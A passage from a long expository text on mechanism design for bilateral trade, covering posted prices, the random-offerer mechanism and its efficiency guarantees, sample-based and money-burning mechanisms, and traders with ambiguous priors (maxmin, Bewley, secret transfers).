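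A seller with cost 50 and a buyer with value 60 could also gain from a sale. If the mechanism sold to them, lowering the seller's report to 30 and raising the buyer's to 70 could not change the price. Those reports lead to a price of 40, which a seller with cost 50 refuses, so the mechanism misses this sale. It does complete every sale with a cost below 40 and a value above 40, because otherwise either the seller could claim 30 or the buyer could claim 70 and get the price of 40. The mechanism is a *posted price*, which each trader can accept or refuse.

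Hagerty and Rogerson proved this in 1987 under some technical conditions, and Čopič and Ponsatí proved it in general, including for mechanisms with lotteries. Every such mechanism gives both traders the same payoffs as a price drawn from a fixed lottery, though some look quite different. For example, with values and costs between 0 and 1, a mediator could complete a worthwhile sale with a probability equal to the gap between value and cost, at the price halfway between them. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.7, the sale happens with probability 0.4 at a price of 0.5. A price drawn evenly from 0 to 1 also lands between 0.3 and 0.7 with probability 0.4, and averages 0.5 when it does.

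Posted prices have a practical advantage, because people do not always recognise a dominant strategy. In experiments, some people keep choosing dominated actions when they lose little by doing so. In *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, Velez and Brown (2026) looked for mechanisms that still work when people behave this way. They found that a mechanism in which players just report their types works for every common prior exactly when honesty is a dominant strategy and every lie that changes the outcome leaves the liar worse off. An auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid does not meet this condition, since a bidder who is sure to lose can raise the winner's price without losing anything. A posted price meets it, except for traders whose value equals the price, because a wrong answer changes the outcome only if the other trader accepts, and then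 the person who gave it is worse off.

### What one price can achieve

If the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 earns 1/8, or 75% of the first best, as it did in one equilibrium of the split-the-difference auction. If both values are uniform between 0.6 and 1, the same price earns nothing because every seller refuses it, whereas a price of 0.8 would earn 0.05, or 75% of the first best. A price drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 always has some chance of falling between the two values when the buyer's is higher, but here it earns only 20% of the first best, and that share is proportional to the width of the range.

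A designer who knows a little about the market can do much better. McAfee showed in 2008 that if the seller's median cost is no higher than the buyer's median value, any price *m* between the two medians achieves at least half of the first-best expected gains from trade. The price splits the gain *v* − *c* into a buyer's part, *v* − *m*, and a seller's part, *m* − *c*, and the first best cannot exceed the expected sum of the positive parts. Trading at *m* realizes each positive part whenever the other trader accepts, which happens at least half the time.

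Kang and Vondrák (2019) showed in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* that if both values come from the same distribution, the best price is its mean. This price achieves at least half of the first best, so the designer needs to know only the mean. Kang and Vondrák suggest that this helps explain dark pools, private stock exchanges that often take their price from the midpoint of the bids and offers on a public exchange.

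Without such knowledge about the two distributions, even the best single price can do badly. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 20 dollars. With each dollar added to *x*, the chance that the buyer's value exceeds *x* halves and the chance that the seller's cost is below *x* doubles. A sale is worthwhile in only about one pairing in 70,000. In those pairings the two values are usually close together but can lie anywhere in the range, so any single price falls between the values in few of them. The best price, 10 dollars, earns 14% of the first best. If the range were 40 dollars, the best price would earn 7%.

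Blumrosen and Dobzinski used a family of priors of this kind to show that even a price tailored to the prior cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains from trade. But the share is very small only when worthwhile sales are very rare. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the share a well-chosen price can guarantee declines only logarithmically as these sales become rarer.

### Letting a coin decide who makes the offer

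Brüstle, Cai, Wu and Zhao proposed the *random-offerer mechanism* in 2017. A fair coin picks one of the two traders to name a price, and the other accepts or refuses it, with no further bargaining. The rules do not use the prior.

If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value *v* who offers *b* gains *v* − *b* with probability *b*, so the best offer is *v*/2. The average gain from trade is then 1/8, and by symmetry it is the same when the seller makes the offer. A price of 1/2 also earns 1/8, but unlike a fixed price, the offers adjust when the market changes. A buyer with value 0.9 offers 0.45 if costs are uniform between 0 and 1, but 0.75 if they are uniform between 0.6 and 1. The mechanism therefore earns 75% of the first best in both markets with the same rules. In the market with values up to 20 dollars, buyers with values above 1.44 dollars offer 1.44 dollars less than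 their value, and sellers with costs below 18.56 dollars ask 1.44 dollars more than their cost. The mechanism earns 73% of the first best there, against 14% for the best single price.

The traders also need to know less than in the split-the-difference auction, where each had to predict how the other would shade their price. Here, the person who makes the offer only needs to estimate the other's value, and the person who receives it needs no estimate.

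This mechanism always achieves at least half of the second best. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) attributes the short proof to Ilya Segal. A trader who could design any mechanism for their own benefit could do no better than make a final offer, so whoever makes the offer expects at least as much as they would get from the second-best mechanism. Each trader makes the offer half the time, and the second best is the sum of what the two traders get from the second-best mechanism, so together they expect at least half of it. The argument covers every equilibrium, so the guarantee holds in the strong sense.

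The coin toss's share of the second best can come close to one half. Suppose everyone knows that the object is worth 100 to the buyer, and that the seller accepts an offer *b* between 0 and 99 with probability 1/(100 − *b*). The seller's cost is then 0 with probability 1%, at most 50 with probability 2%, at most 90 with probability 10%, and never above 99. Every offer up to 99 gives the buyer an expected gain of exactly 1, so offering 0 is a best choice, and a tiny change in the prior would make it the only one. If the buyer makes that offer, the object sells 1% of the time with a gain of 100, for an average gain of 1. If the seller makes the offer, the seller asks for 100 and always sells, for an average gain of 5.6. The coin toss therefore yields 3.3 on average, which is 59% of the second best, since a fixed price of 100 would yield 5.6. If the buyer's value were a million and the prior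 had the same form, the share would be 53%.

### How close it comes to the first best

Liu and colleagues proved that the second best is at least half of the first best, so the random-offerer mechanism earns at least a quarter of the first best. Comparing the mechanism directly with the first best gives a higher guarantee. In 2022 Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved the first guarantee that holds for all independent priors, about 12%, and Fei raised it to 31.8% the same year. Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, raised it only slightly, to 1/π. Two months later Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, raised it to 1/*e*, or 36.8%.

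The proof uses a square in which each point is a pairing of a buyer and a seller, with buyers ordered from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up. The pairings in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost fill a region around the corner where the highest-value buyers meet the lowest-cost sellers. Suppose this region shrinks towards that corner by one random factor in the buyers' direction and another in the sellers' direction, with the two factors always multiplying to 1/*e*. The edge of the smaller region gives every seller a price to ask and every buyer a price to offer. If a lottery with suitable odds decides which of these two pricing rules applies, the trader who names the price earns exactly 1/*e* of the first best on average. Traders who choose their own offers earn at least as much, and the gains from trade are at least the profit of the trader who made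 the offer.

Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer found a prior on which the mechanism achieves less than 49.5% of the first best, which ended the hope that it always achieves at least half. Cai, Gupta, Li and Mehta used an AI-guided evolutionary search to find a prior at 48.2%, and Jo found one at 46.0%. The lowest figure so far is 43.7%, from Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*.

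Shang and Chen start with a buyer whose chance of accepting a price is inversely proportional to that price. A seller with no costs then earns the same from every price, and a seller with any cost does best to ask for the highest price a buyer could accept. Lowering some buyers' values cannot lead sellers to ask for less, so Shang and Chen can move those buyers to the values at which buyers' own offers waste the most. They give many sellers the lowest cost and spread out the rest so that nearly every buyer offers only that lowest cost. One such layer cannot push the mechanism below half of the first best. But if a shrunken copy of the whole seller distribution replaces the group at the lowest cost, and this is repeated inside the copy, the losses add up and the share of the first best falls towards 43.7%.

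So the worst case for a single sale lies between 36.8% and 43.7%. Bei, Wu and Zhou showed that the worst case is exactly 1/*e* in markets with many traders, where an outside constraint may limit which sales can take place together.

### Why asking only for values guarantees nothing

Players do not report their values in the random-offerer mechanism. Hartline proved that when players do report their values, and honest reporting must be an equilibrium for every prior, no mechanism can guarantee any fixed positive share of the second best or the first best.

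Suppose such a mechanism completes every worthwhile sale with probability at least *r*, and that the probability is exactly *r* when the seller's cost is 30 and the buyer's value is 70. The buyer could instead report a value just above 30. The mechanism would still complete the sale with probability at least *r*, and it could charge no more than the reported value, since a buyer who really had that value must not lose. The buyer can get arbitrarily close to 40*r* by lying, so reporting truthfully must bring at least 40*r*. The seller could likewise report a cost just below 70, and so must also get at least 40*r*. Together the traders need at least 80*r*, but their sale creates an expected gain of only 40*r*, so *r* must be zero unless someone subsidizes the sale.

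Under any mechanism of this kind, some pairs of traders who could gain from trading almost never trade. Even if a market consists of just such a pair and both traders know it, the mediator has to treat their reports as in any other market. Under the random-offerer mechanism, by contrast, a buyer who knows that the seller's cost is 30 offers 30, a seller who knows that the buyer's value is 70 asks for 70, and the sale goes through whichever of them makes the offer.

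The revelation principle does not remove this gap, because a mediator needs the prior to work out what the traders would offer. Bergemann and Morris's equivalence does not apply either, because it concerns designers who want one fixed outcome for each combination of values. Under the random-offerer mechanism, the same two values can lead to a sale in one market and no sale in another, because traders in the two markets hold different beliefs about each other.

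The mediator could also ask the traders for the prior. In the simplest version, both report it, and the mediator cancels the sale if the reports differ and otherwise runs the second-best mechanism for the reported prior. Neither trader gains by misreporting the prior if the other reports it truthfully, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the traders achieve the full second best. Hartline regards results of this type, which economists have also proved for auctions and public goods, as "negative results for the model". One problem is that two traders whose estimates differ in the third decimal place would never trade, and another is that reporting the same false prior could also be an equilibrium. The rules do not depend on the prior, as Wilson demanded, but the scheme still relies on all the common knowledge that he wanted to do without.

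The gap also appears outside simple sales. When several bidders have the same limited budget, an auction in which everybody pays their own bid achieves the highest possible welfare for a broad class of priors, even if the auctioneer doesn't know the prior. Feng and Hartline showed in 2018 that no honest direct mechanism can guarantee more than 99% of that welfare, and that one of them guarantees 37%. A seller who knows only one past customer's value *s* can ask the next customer to accept or refuse a price of 0.824*s* before revealing *s*. Customers who know the market compare their own value with the average price they expect, so their answers reflect knowledge the seller lacks. For one common class of priors, this guarantees 77.2% of the best possible revenue, while no honest direct mechanism can guarantee more than 64.8%.

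### What past values can buy

If the seller, the buyer and an earlier trader all have values from the same distribution, a designer who sees only the earlier trader's value can post it as the price and achieve half of the first-best gains from trade on average. Suppose any three different values are assigned at random to the three traders. A sale happens in only one of the six possible assignments, when the seller has the lowest value and the buyer the highest, and the gain is the difference between them. In the first best, a seller with the lowest value also sells to a buyer with the middle one, and a seller with the middle value to a buyer with the highest. Those two gains add up to the same difference, so the first best is twice as large, whatever the distribution.

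*Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) compares this with what a sample guarantees in other settings. If the two distributions differ, but at every price the buyer is at least as likely as the seller to have a value above it, then posting one past buyer's value as the price guarantees a quarter of the first best, and cannot guarantee more than 7/16. The paper also studies a broker who sees two past values, charges the buyer the higher one, pays the seller the lower one and keeps the difference. When all values come from the same distribution, this guarantees 7/24 of the first best, or about 29%. A broker who knows both distributions exactly and maximises profit can leave an arbitrarily small share of the gains, so here the traders benefit when the broker knows less.

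More data does not always make posted prices perform well. With unlimited samples, the designer could find the best price, but in the market with values up to 20 dollars, that price still earns only 14%.

### What destroying money can buy

A mediator could also charge the buyer more than the seller receives and destroy the difference. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, proved that this can help when the mechanism has dominant strategies and uses lotteries. It doesn't help if the mechanism has dominant strategies but no lotteries, or if honesty only has to be an equilibrium.

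Suppose a mechanism without lotteries sells when the cost is 0 and the value is 1, and also when the cost is 10 and the value is 11. It must then also sell when the cost is 0 and the value is 11. In that sale, the buyer could claim a value of 1, so she pays at most 1, and the seller could claim a cost of 10, so he receives at least 10. Somebody would have to supply the difference of at least 9, so the mechanism has to give up one of the first two sales.

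A mechanism with lotteries can make both sales with some probability, because it can complete the sale between a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with value 11 more often than the other two. If it may also charge the buyer more than it pays the seller, it is no longer limited to lotteries over single prices. At values in between, however, the difference between the two payments is wasted. By linking many such pairs, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker built priors under which each trader's expected gain is arbitrarily many times larger than under any posted price, even after subtracting the wasted money.

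The improvement is only over posted prices. For any share of the first best, however small, there are priors for which no dominant-strategy mechanism achieves that share without a subsidy, even if the destroyed money counts as a gain. The mechanisms that improve on posted prices are also designed for a specific prior, although honest reporting is a dominant strategy whatever the prior is.

With more traders, a mechanism that gives up a little money and a little trade can get closer to the efficient outcome. Suppose three sellers have costs of 1, 2 and 3, and three buyers have values of 9, 7 and 5. All three sales are worthwhile, for a total gain of 15. In the simplest version of a mechanism McAfee proposed in 1992, the least valuable pair drops out and sets the prices. The two remaining buyers pay 5 each, the two remaining sellers receive 3 each, and 4 is left over. The gain from trade is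 13. No trader's report affects their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy, and the rules use no prior. In general, the mechanism loses at most the least valuable of *k* worthwhile sales, so it achieves at least 1 − 1/*k* of the first-best gain, a guarantee that falls to zero with a single pair of traders.

### When the traders are wrong

The random-offerer mechanism does not require the designer to know the prior, but its guarantees fail if the traders don't know it. Suppose both values are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, but both traders believe they are uniform between 0 and 1. Buyers then offer at most 0.3 and sellers ask for at least 0.7, so they never trade. The fixed price of 1/2 would have achieved 75% of the first-best gains from trade in this market.

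Traders usually have some basis for their beliefs, though. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies traders who learn from past cases. When the seller names the price, they sample values from the buyer's true distribution and stop whenever they like, as long as at least one value is above their cost. They then ask for the price that would have earned the most profit on those samples. When the buyer names the price, they do the same with past costs. For any two distributions, at least one of these two arrangements earns at least 1/25.2 of the first best, so choosing between them by coin toss earns at least 1/50.4, or about 2%. If traders choose prices that would have earned only half of the best profit on their samples, the guarantee halves too.

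This result is surprising because such a seller may earn a negligible share of the revenue that the true prior would allow. Deng and colleagues showed that, for a seller without costs, the *total* gain from a price based on samples is on average at least an eighth of the best possible revenue. The best revenue of sellers and the best profit of buyers together are at least a fixed share of the first best, so the total gains are as well.

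The proof guarantees 2% in the worst case, but the share is much higher in simple markets. Suppose a seller looks at past buyers until one has a value above the seller's cost, then asks for exactly that value. With uniform priors, this achieves two thirds of the first best, slightly less than a seller who knows the prior would get. The table shows the share of the first best that each protocol achieves when both values are uniform over the same range.

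| True range of both values | Price fixed at 1/2 | Price drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | Price copied from one past trader | Random offerer, traders know the range | Random offerer, each offer copies one past value | Random offerer, traders believe the range is 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 67% | 38% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 75% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 67% | 0% |

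In the second row, the traders' mistake ruins the buyers' offers, which are at most 0.5, so no seller accepts them. It does not ruin the sellers' offers, because sellers need to know only the top of the buyers' range, and they are right about that.

Deng and colleagues' guarantee requires samples from the distribution that the other trader is actually drawn from. A seller whose samples come from the market ten years ago, or from another town, could ask a price that no buyer will pay.

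## Traders who hold a set of priors

A trader who has seen a few past prices may not trust them enough to settle on one prior. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described this kind of caution with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and blue. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single prior explains this, because someone who thinks red has less than an even chance in the second urn must think blue has more.

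A maxmin player, who judges each bet by the prior in a set that is worst for it, would make the same choice. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet that pays 10 dollars on red is worth 3 dollars in the worst case, and so is the same bet on blue. Either bet on the first urn is worth 5 dollars. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this theory its standard form in 1989.

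The proof that no protocol completes every worthwhile sale does not apply to maxmin traders, because the prior that looks worst to a high-value buyer may not look worst to a low-value one.

### When the worst case is always no sale

Suppose costs and values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the traders know nothing else. Each trader's set of priors then contains every probability distribution on that range, so the worst case is the worst type of the other trader. The traders use the split-the-difference auction, and sellers ask for exactly their cost.

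A buyer with value 0.7 who bids 0.7 gains nothing in the worst case, when the seller's cost is higher than the bid. A buyer who bids 0.9 could end up paying 0.9 and losing 0.2. No bid guarantees a gain, because the seller's cost could be 1, so honesty is a best choice for the buyer. The same reasoning applies to the seller. If both are honest, they complete every worthwhile sale without a subsidy.

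De Castro and Yannelis (2018), in *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility*, proved that total ignorance has this effect far beyond sales. They assume that each player's payoff depends only on their own type, and that preferences are complete (players can rank any two options), transitive (their rankings are consistent), continuous (a negligible change does not reverse a ranking) and monotonic (players prefer more to less). Under these conditions, every efficient allocation is incentive compatible if and only if players judge options by the worst case under total ignorance.

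A short argument shows why total ignorance is enough. Suppose an efficient plan gave a seller of type *t* a reason to claim type *t′*. Changing the plan to treat type *t* exactly as it treats type *t′* would make the seller of type *t* better off. The buyer judges a plan by its worst result over all seller types, and the new plan can only give the buyer results that were already possible under the old one, so the buyer's worst case can't get worse. The change would help one type and hurt nobody, so the original plan was not efficient.

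The argument works only if the buyer considers only the worst case. Suppose every prior in the buyer's set gives at least a 10% chance that the seller's cost is 0, with no other restrictions. A buyer with value 0.7 who bids honestly is guaranteed an expected gain of at least 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. A bid of 0.01 raises that guarantee to almost 0.07, so the buyer bids below 0.7.

### What the worst case leaves undecided

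Honest bidding in the auction is only tied for best. For a buyer with value 0.7, every bid from 0 to 0.7 has a worst-case payoff of zero. Any pair of strategies in which buyers never bid above their value and sellers never ask below their cost is an equilibrium. In one equilibrium everyone is honest, and in another every seller asks for 1, every buyer bids 0, and nobody trades. The auction therefore guarantees efficiency only in the weak sense that some equilibrium is efficient.

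The theorem's standard of efficiency is just as undemanding, because it ranks plans by each player's own worst case. Under any voluntary plan without a subsidy, a buyer who meets a seller with cost 1 gains nothing, since there is no gain to share and the seller must not lose. Every buyer's worst case is therefore at most zero, and so is every seller's. This makes a plan under which nobody ever trades efficient too. The theorem shows that honesty can support the plan that completes every worthwhile sale, but it gives the traders no reason to prefer that plan.

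Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, calls unrestricted beliefs a "rather extreme assumption" and argues that the result holds because the traders are certain they will not trade. Such traders have nothing to lose by telling the truth, but they also have no reason to take part, so a fee of even one cent would keep all of them out.

A natural tie-breaking rule discourages honesty. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, studied players who choose the action with the best worst case and break ties by the best possible case. If sellers were honest, a buyer with value 0.7 would bid as little as possible, because the buyer's best case is a seller with cost 0. Nehama proved that, with such players, equilibria in the split-the-difference auction use at most two prices.

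In Nehama's example, the buyer's value lies between 20 and 40 and the seller's cost between 10 and 30. In one equilibrium, buyers with values above 35 bid 35 and the rest bid 15, while sellers with costs of up to 15 ask for 15 and the rest ask for 35. A buyer with value 30 and a seller with cost 20 therefore don't trade, and they lose a joint gain of 10. If the value and cost were in fact uniformly distributed over their ranges, the traders would complete only half of the worthwhile sales and get 69% of the first best. Another equilibrium uses the single price of 25 and would get 81%.

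Nehama also showed that this rule is the finest tie-breaking rule that meets three conditions: an action that is at least as good in every case must rank at least as high, renaming the cases must not change the choice, and neither must splitting one case into two with identical results. So an equilibrium that survives this rule also survives every other rule that meets these conditions. The honest equilibrium does not survive this rule.

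Better rules can remove some bad equilibria. Guo and Yannelis (2021), in *Full Implementation under Ambiguity*, constructed a mechanism for players in total ignorance with finitely many types, in which players send more than a report of their type. If the players settle on lies that lead to an unacceptable outcome, one of them gains by blowing the whistle and proposing a different plan. In exchange economies, every equilibrium of the mechanism is then efficient and voluntary. But efficiency is again judged by worst-case rankings, and by that standard never trading is efficient in the sale. A pattern of lies can be ruled out if it lowers some player's worst case, but shading in the auction lowers nobody's, so it doesn't meet this condition.

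A maxmin player may also want to randomise. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between red and blue in Ellsberg's second urn wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. *Randomization under ambiguity* (Liu, Song and Yannelis, 2020) allows players to hedge their reports in this way and also allows lotteries as outcomes, and De Castro and Yannelis's result still holds. In the sale, it holds because a seller with cost 1 would refuse any bid below 1, including one the buyer chose by tossing a coin.

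### When the traders know each other's average value

Wolitzky studied a less extreme case. Costs and values again lie between 0 and 1, and each trader knows the other's average, *c*\* for the seller's cost and *v*\* for the buyer's value, but little else. This could happen if two people share a prior about what a house is worth to each of them, but neither knows how much the other has since learned. A survey might change the buyer's estimate, but the average of the estimates it could lead to equals the average of the shared prior.

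Provided that each trader's set of priors includes certain distributions with only two possible values, efficient trade is possible if and only if

[*c*\*/(1 − *c*\*)] ln(1/*c*\*) + [(1 − *v*\*)/*v*\*] ln(1/(1 − *v*\*)) ≥ 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Efficient trade here means a mechanism that is incentive compatible for maxmin traders, voluntary and unsubsidised, and that completes every worthwhile sale.

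| Average cost *c*\* | Average value *v*\* | Left side of the condition | Is efficient trade possible? | Does a reference price achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.53 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.22 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.03 | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | No | No |

In the uniform example, where no protocol could get more than 84% of the first best, the average cost and average value are both 0.5. Maxmin traders who know only those averages can trade efficiently, so knowing less about the distribution helps here. Efficient trade becomes harder as the average cost falls and the average value rises, because both traders become more confident of a sale and are more tempted to misreport their cost or value to get a better price.

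The condition comes from modifying the earlier proof. With an ordinary prior, a buyer will be honest only if expected profit rises with value at a rate equal to the chance of getting the object. For a maxmin buyer, the rate must be at least the smallest chance of getting the object under any prior in the set. If the average cost is 0.2, that smallest chance for a buyer with value *v* is (*v* − 0.2)/*v*, because any more probability on costs of *v* or above would push the average over 0.2. Adding up these rates from 0.2 to 1 gives a buyer with value 1 a profit of at least 0.478. If the average value is 0.8, a seller with cost 0 must also get at least 0.478.

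Under one prior in these sets, the cost is 0 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 1, and the value is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. A trader's worst-case expectation can't exceed their expectation under this prior, so the two traders' average gains under it must total at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.478 = 0.765. But trade creates a gain of 1 with probability 0.64 and no gain otherwise, so somebody else would have to supply the difference between 0.765 and 0.64. If the average cost is 0.3 and the average value is 0.7, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.474, which is less than the 0.49 that trade creates.

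### Why a small lie becomes expensive

To show that the condition is also sufficient, Wolitzky constructed a double auction in which each trader keeps a share of the gains that depends only on their own report. A buyer who reports a value *v* above the average cost keeps the share

1 − [*c*\*/(*v* − *c*\*)] ln(*v*/*c*\*).

Suppose *c*\* is 0.3 and the buyer's value is 0.6. The worst prior for an honest buyer is the one that makes a profitable sale least likely. Under this prior, the cost is 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. The buyer's share of the gains from trade is 0.307, so a sale at cost 0 gives the buyer 0.184, and the buyer's expected gain under this prior is 0.092.

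If the buyer reports 0.5 instead, a sale at cost 0 earns the buyer 0.217. But the worst prior now divides its probability between costs of 0 and 0.5. To keep the average at 0.3, it must put only 0.4 on a cost of 0, so the worst-case expectation falls to 0.087. Under the worst prior, the lie therefore reduces the chance of a sale at cost 0 by a fifth. A buyer with an ordinary prior would lose only sales with costs between 0.5 and 0.6, which are worth at most 0.1. Shading therefore benefits the buyer in an ordinary double auction but not here.

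When the cost is 0 and the value is 1, the gains from trade are 1. The two shares total 0.968 for averages of 0.3 and 0.7, just within those gains, and 1.195 for averages of 0.2 and 0.8, which exceeds them.

The auction can leave a lot of money unclaimed. With averages of 0.3 and 0.7, a seller with cost 0.4 and a buyer with value 0.6 each keep 31% of the 0.2 gain from trade. The buyer pays 0.539 and the seller receives 0.461, leaving 0.077 that goes to neither. The object always ends up with the trader who values it more, but the outcome is ex post efficient only if the leftover money counts.

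A much simpler rule avoids this waste when the average cost is at least as high as the average value. The mediator sets a *reference price* between the two averages. If both traders accept it, they trade at that price. If one refuses but the sale is still worthwhile, they trade at the value or cost reported by the one who refused. For example, with both averages and the reference price at 0.5, a seller with cost 0.3 and a buyer with value 0.4 trade at 0.4, whereas they would not trade at an ordinary posted price of 0.5.

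One prior in the buyer's set puts the seller's cost at 0.5 with certainty, and under that prior no report below 0.5 leads to a sale. This counts against reporting 0.35, which would otherwise seem attractive because the buyer in this example pays their whole value. A buyer with value 0.6 has a real reason to be honest, because a report below 0.5 could lose the sale and any report above 0.5 leaves the price unchanged.

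The rule fails if the average cost is below the average value. Suppose the averages are 0.3 and 0.7 and the reference price is 0.5. Because the cost is 0.3 on average, a buyer with value 0.4 who reports 0.35 has some chance of a sale under every prior in the set. The buyer profits if the sale happens, whereas an honest report never brings a profit.

Even where the reference price works, a buyer with value 0.4 never gains by being honest and would sometimes gain by lying. Wolitzky fixed this, under slightly stronger assumptions, by letting the trader who refuses the reference price keep a small share of the gains, so that honesty is no longer dominated. But such a buyer can still be certain of no sale, in which case honesty and understating the value do equally well in the worst case. Buyers with values up to the average cost and sellers with costs down to the average value remain indifferent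 in this way.

Greater ignorance about the prior doesn't always make efficient trade easier. Two traders who are certain that a sale is worthwhile can trade at a fixed price. If both also allow for a prior under which the sale may not be worthwhile, efficient trade can become impossible.

### Knowing something about a rival

The resident who had read the engineer's report knew how much the road was worth to a neighbour, and no menu of payments could make the resident reveal it. Song (2018), in *Efficient Implementation with Interdependent Valuations and Maxmin Agents*, examined the same difficulty when several people want one object and each has some information about what it is worth to the others.

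Two bidders with the same information about their own value rank the options on any menu the same way, so they expect the same profit, and that profit must rise with their own value at the same rate. With an ordinary prior, this rate equals the chance of winning. But if one of them knows that a rival values the object highly, efficiency requires that bidder to win less often than the other, say 40% of the time instead of 60%. Their profits would then have to rise at different rates, which is a contradiction.

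A maxmin bidder's rate only has to lie between the smallest and the largest chance of winning that the set of priors allows. Suppose the bidder gives a main prior a weight of 1 − *ε* and lets the remaining weight *ε* fall anywhere. With *ε* at one sixth, the 60% chance becomes a range from 50% to 67%, and the 40% chance becomes a range from 33% to 50%, so a rate of 50% works for both bidders. If private information about rivals can change the chance of winning by *D*, then by Song's formula *ε* must be at least *D*/(1 + *D*).

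This amount of ambiguity is also sufficient if each bidder's value is linear in their information and that information affects their own value more than their rivals' values. When each bidder's information matters little to the others, as is often the case in a large market, *D* is small and a little ambiguity is enough. Song's result covers only incentives, not budget balance or voluntary participation.

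### Players who act only when their priors agree

Ambiguity affects players very differently in the model Truman Bewley proposed in 1986. A Bewley player prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior in the set. For the old radio with a 30% to 70% chance of being worth 50 dollars, a Bewley shopper pays at most 15 dollars, as a maxmin shopper does, but a Bewley owner will not sell it for less than 35 dollars. At prices in between, neither can rank trading and not trading, so they keep what they have.

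*Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) requires honesty to be best under every prior in a player's set. This can be very strict even when the set is tiny. Suppose costs are thought to be uniform between 0 and 1, and a buyer who reports *w* pays *w*²/2 whether or not there is a sale, and gets the object whenever the cost is below *w*. A buyer with value 0.6 who reports 0.59 loses only 0.00005 on average. The lie lowers the payment by 0.00595 and changes the sale only if the cost is between 0.59 and 0.6. Now suppose the set also includes a prior that is 99% uniform and gives a 1% chance that the cost is exactly 1. Under that prior, the buyer does better by lying. With less ambiguity, a smaller lie would still be profitable, because the average loss under the uniform prior shrinks with the square of the lie, while the saving shrinks only in proportion to it.

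Lopomo and colleagues proved that this happens generally when values are continuous and players with neighbouring values share a sufficiently rich set of priors. If, in addition, a higher value never reduces a player's chance of getting the object, as in the efficient sale, honesty must be a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others' types are. Vickrey showed that efficient trade then requires a subsidy. The expected-externality payments, which balance the budget under one exact prior, stop working as soon as players have the slightest doubt about that prior.

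A much weaker requirement would be that no single lie is better than honesty under every prior in the set. It suits players who are honest by default and lie only if lying is better under every prior. Wolitzky notes that the maxmin requirement lies between this one and the stronger one. Whether ambiguity makes efficient trade easier or harder therefore depends on what players do when honesty is better under some of their priors and lying is better under others.

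Bewley players may also be unsure of their own values. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows only that an object is worth between 40 and 60 to them has no dominant strategy, because no bid is best for every value in that range. In *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015) proved that all dominant-strategy mechanisms are inadequate for such bidders in auctions of several identical goods. But if bidders merely avoid dominated bids, the Vickrey auction does nearly as well in the worst case as any mechanism could.

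### Ambiguity that the designer creates

A designer can also exploit maxmin players by keeping part of the rules secret. In Guo (2019), *Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Transfers*, the designer commits to one payment rule but gives the players only a list of possible rules. This solves the problem of the two residents with correlated values, where any balanced bet that punished a liar would also reward the other resident for making honest reports look false.

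Each of those residents values the road at 20 or 90, the work costs 100, and the two values match with probability 0.8. If the work goes ahead, they share the cost in proportion to their reports. The coordinator also picks one of two bets in secret:

- Under the first bet, B pays A 20 if the reports match, and A pays B 80 if they differ.
- Under the second, A pays B 20 if they match, and B pays A 80 if they differ.

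The stakes are the same as in the earlier bets, so an honest resident again breaks even on average if the other is honest. If A lies, A expects to lose 60 under the first bet and gain 60 under the second, but a maxmin player considers only the loss. B considers only the second bet for the same reason. Lying about a value of 90 saves about 24 on the cost of the road, less than the expected loss of 60, so both are honest. The decision is right, participation is voluntary, and the payments cover the cost exactly.

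Guo proved that with finitely many types and a common prior, designers can use secret payments of this kind to achieve every efficient decision rule, with voluntary participation and a balanced budget, if and only if each player's beliefs about the others differ from type to type. This holds even with two players. Almost all priors over a fixed, finite set of types meet the condition, but it fails when values are independent, as they are in the basic sale, so these payments don't help the two traders there.

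The bets still depend on exact odds. If the values matched with probability 0.75, one of the two bets would again cost an honest resident 5 on average. A resident who values the road at 20 expects to gain less than 1 from it, so they would stay out. The scheme also requires each resident to think that the bet unfavourable to them is the likelier one. A resident with value 90 would lie unless they thought that bet had at least a 70% chance, and the bet that is unfavourable to A is favourable to B. If both thought that the coordinator had tossed a fair coin, both would lie.

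Guo contrasts this method with the work of Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, who let a seller keep secret the rule for who gets the object and what they pay. The seller chooses from a list of rules that all bring in the same expected revenue, so bidders cannot exclude any of them. The seller earns more than from the best ordinary auction, even though bidders' values are independent. Bose and Renou instead use a mediator whose messages leave the players with several possible beliefs about one another.

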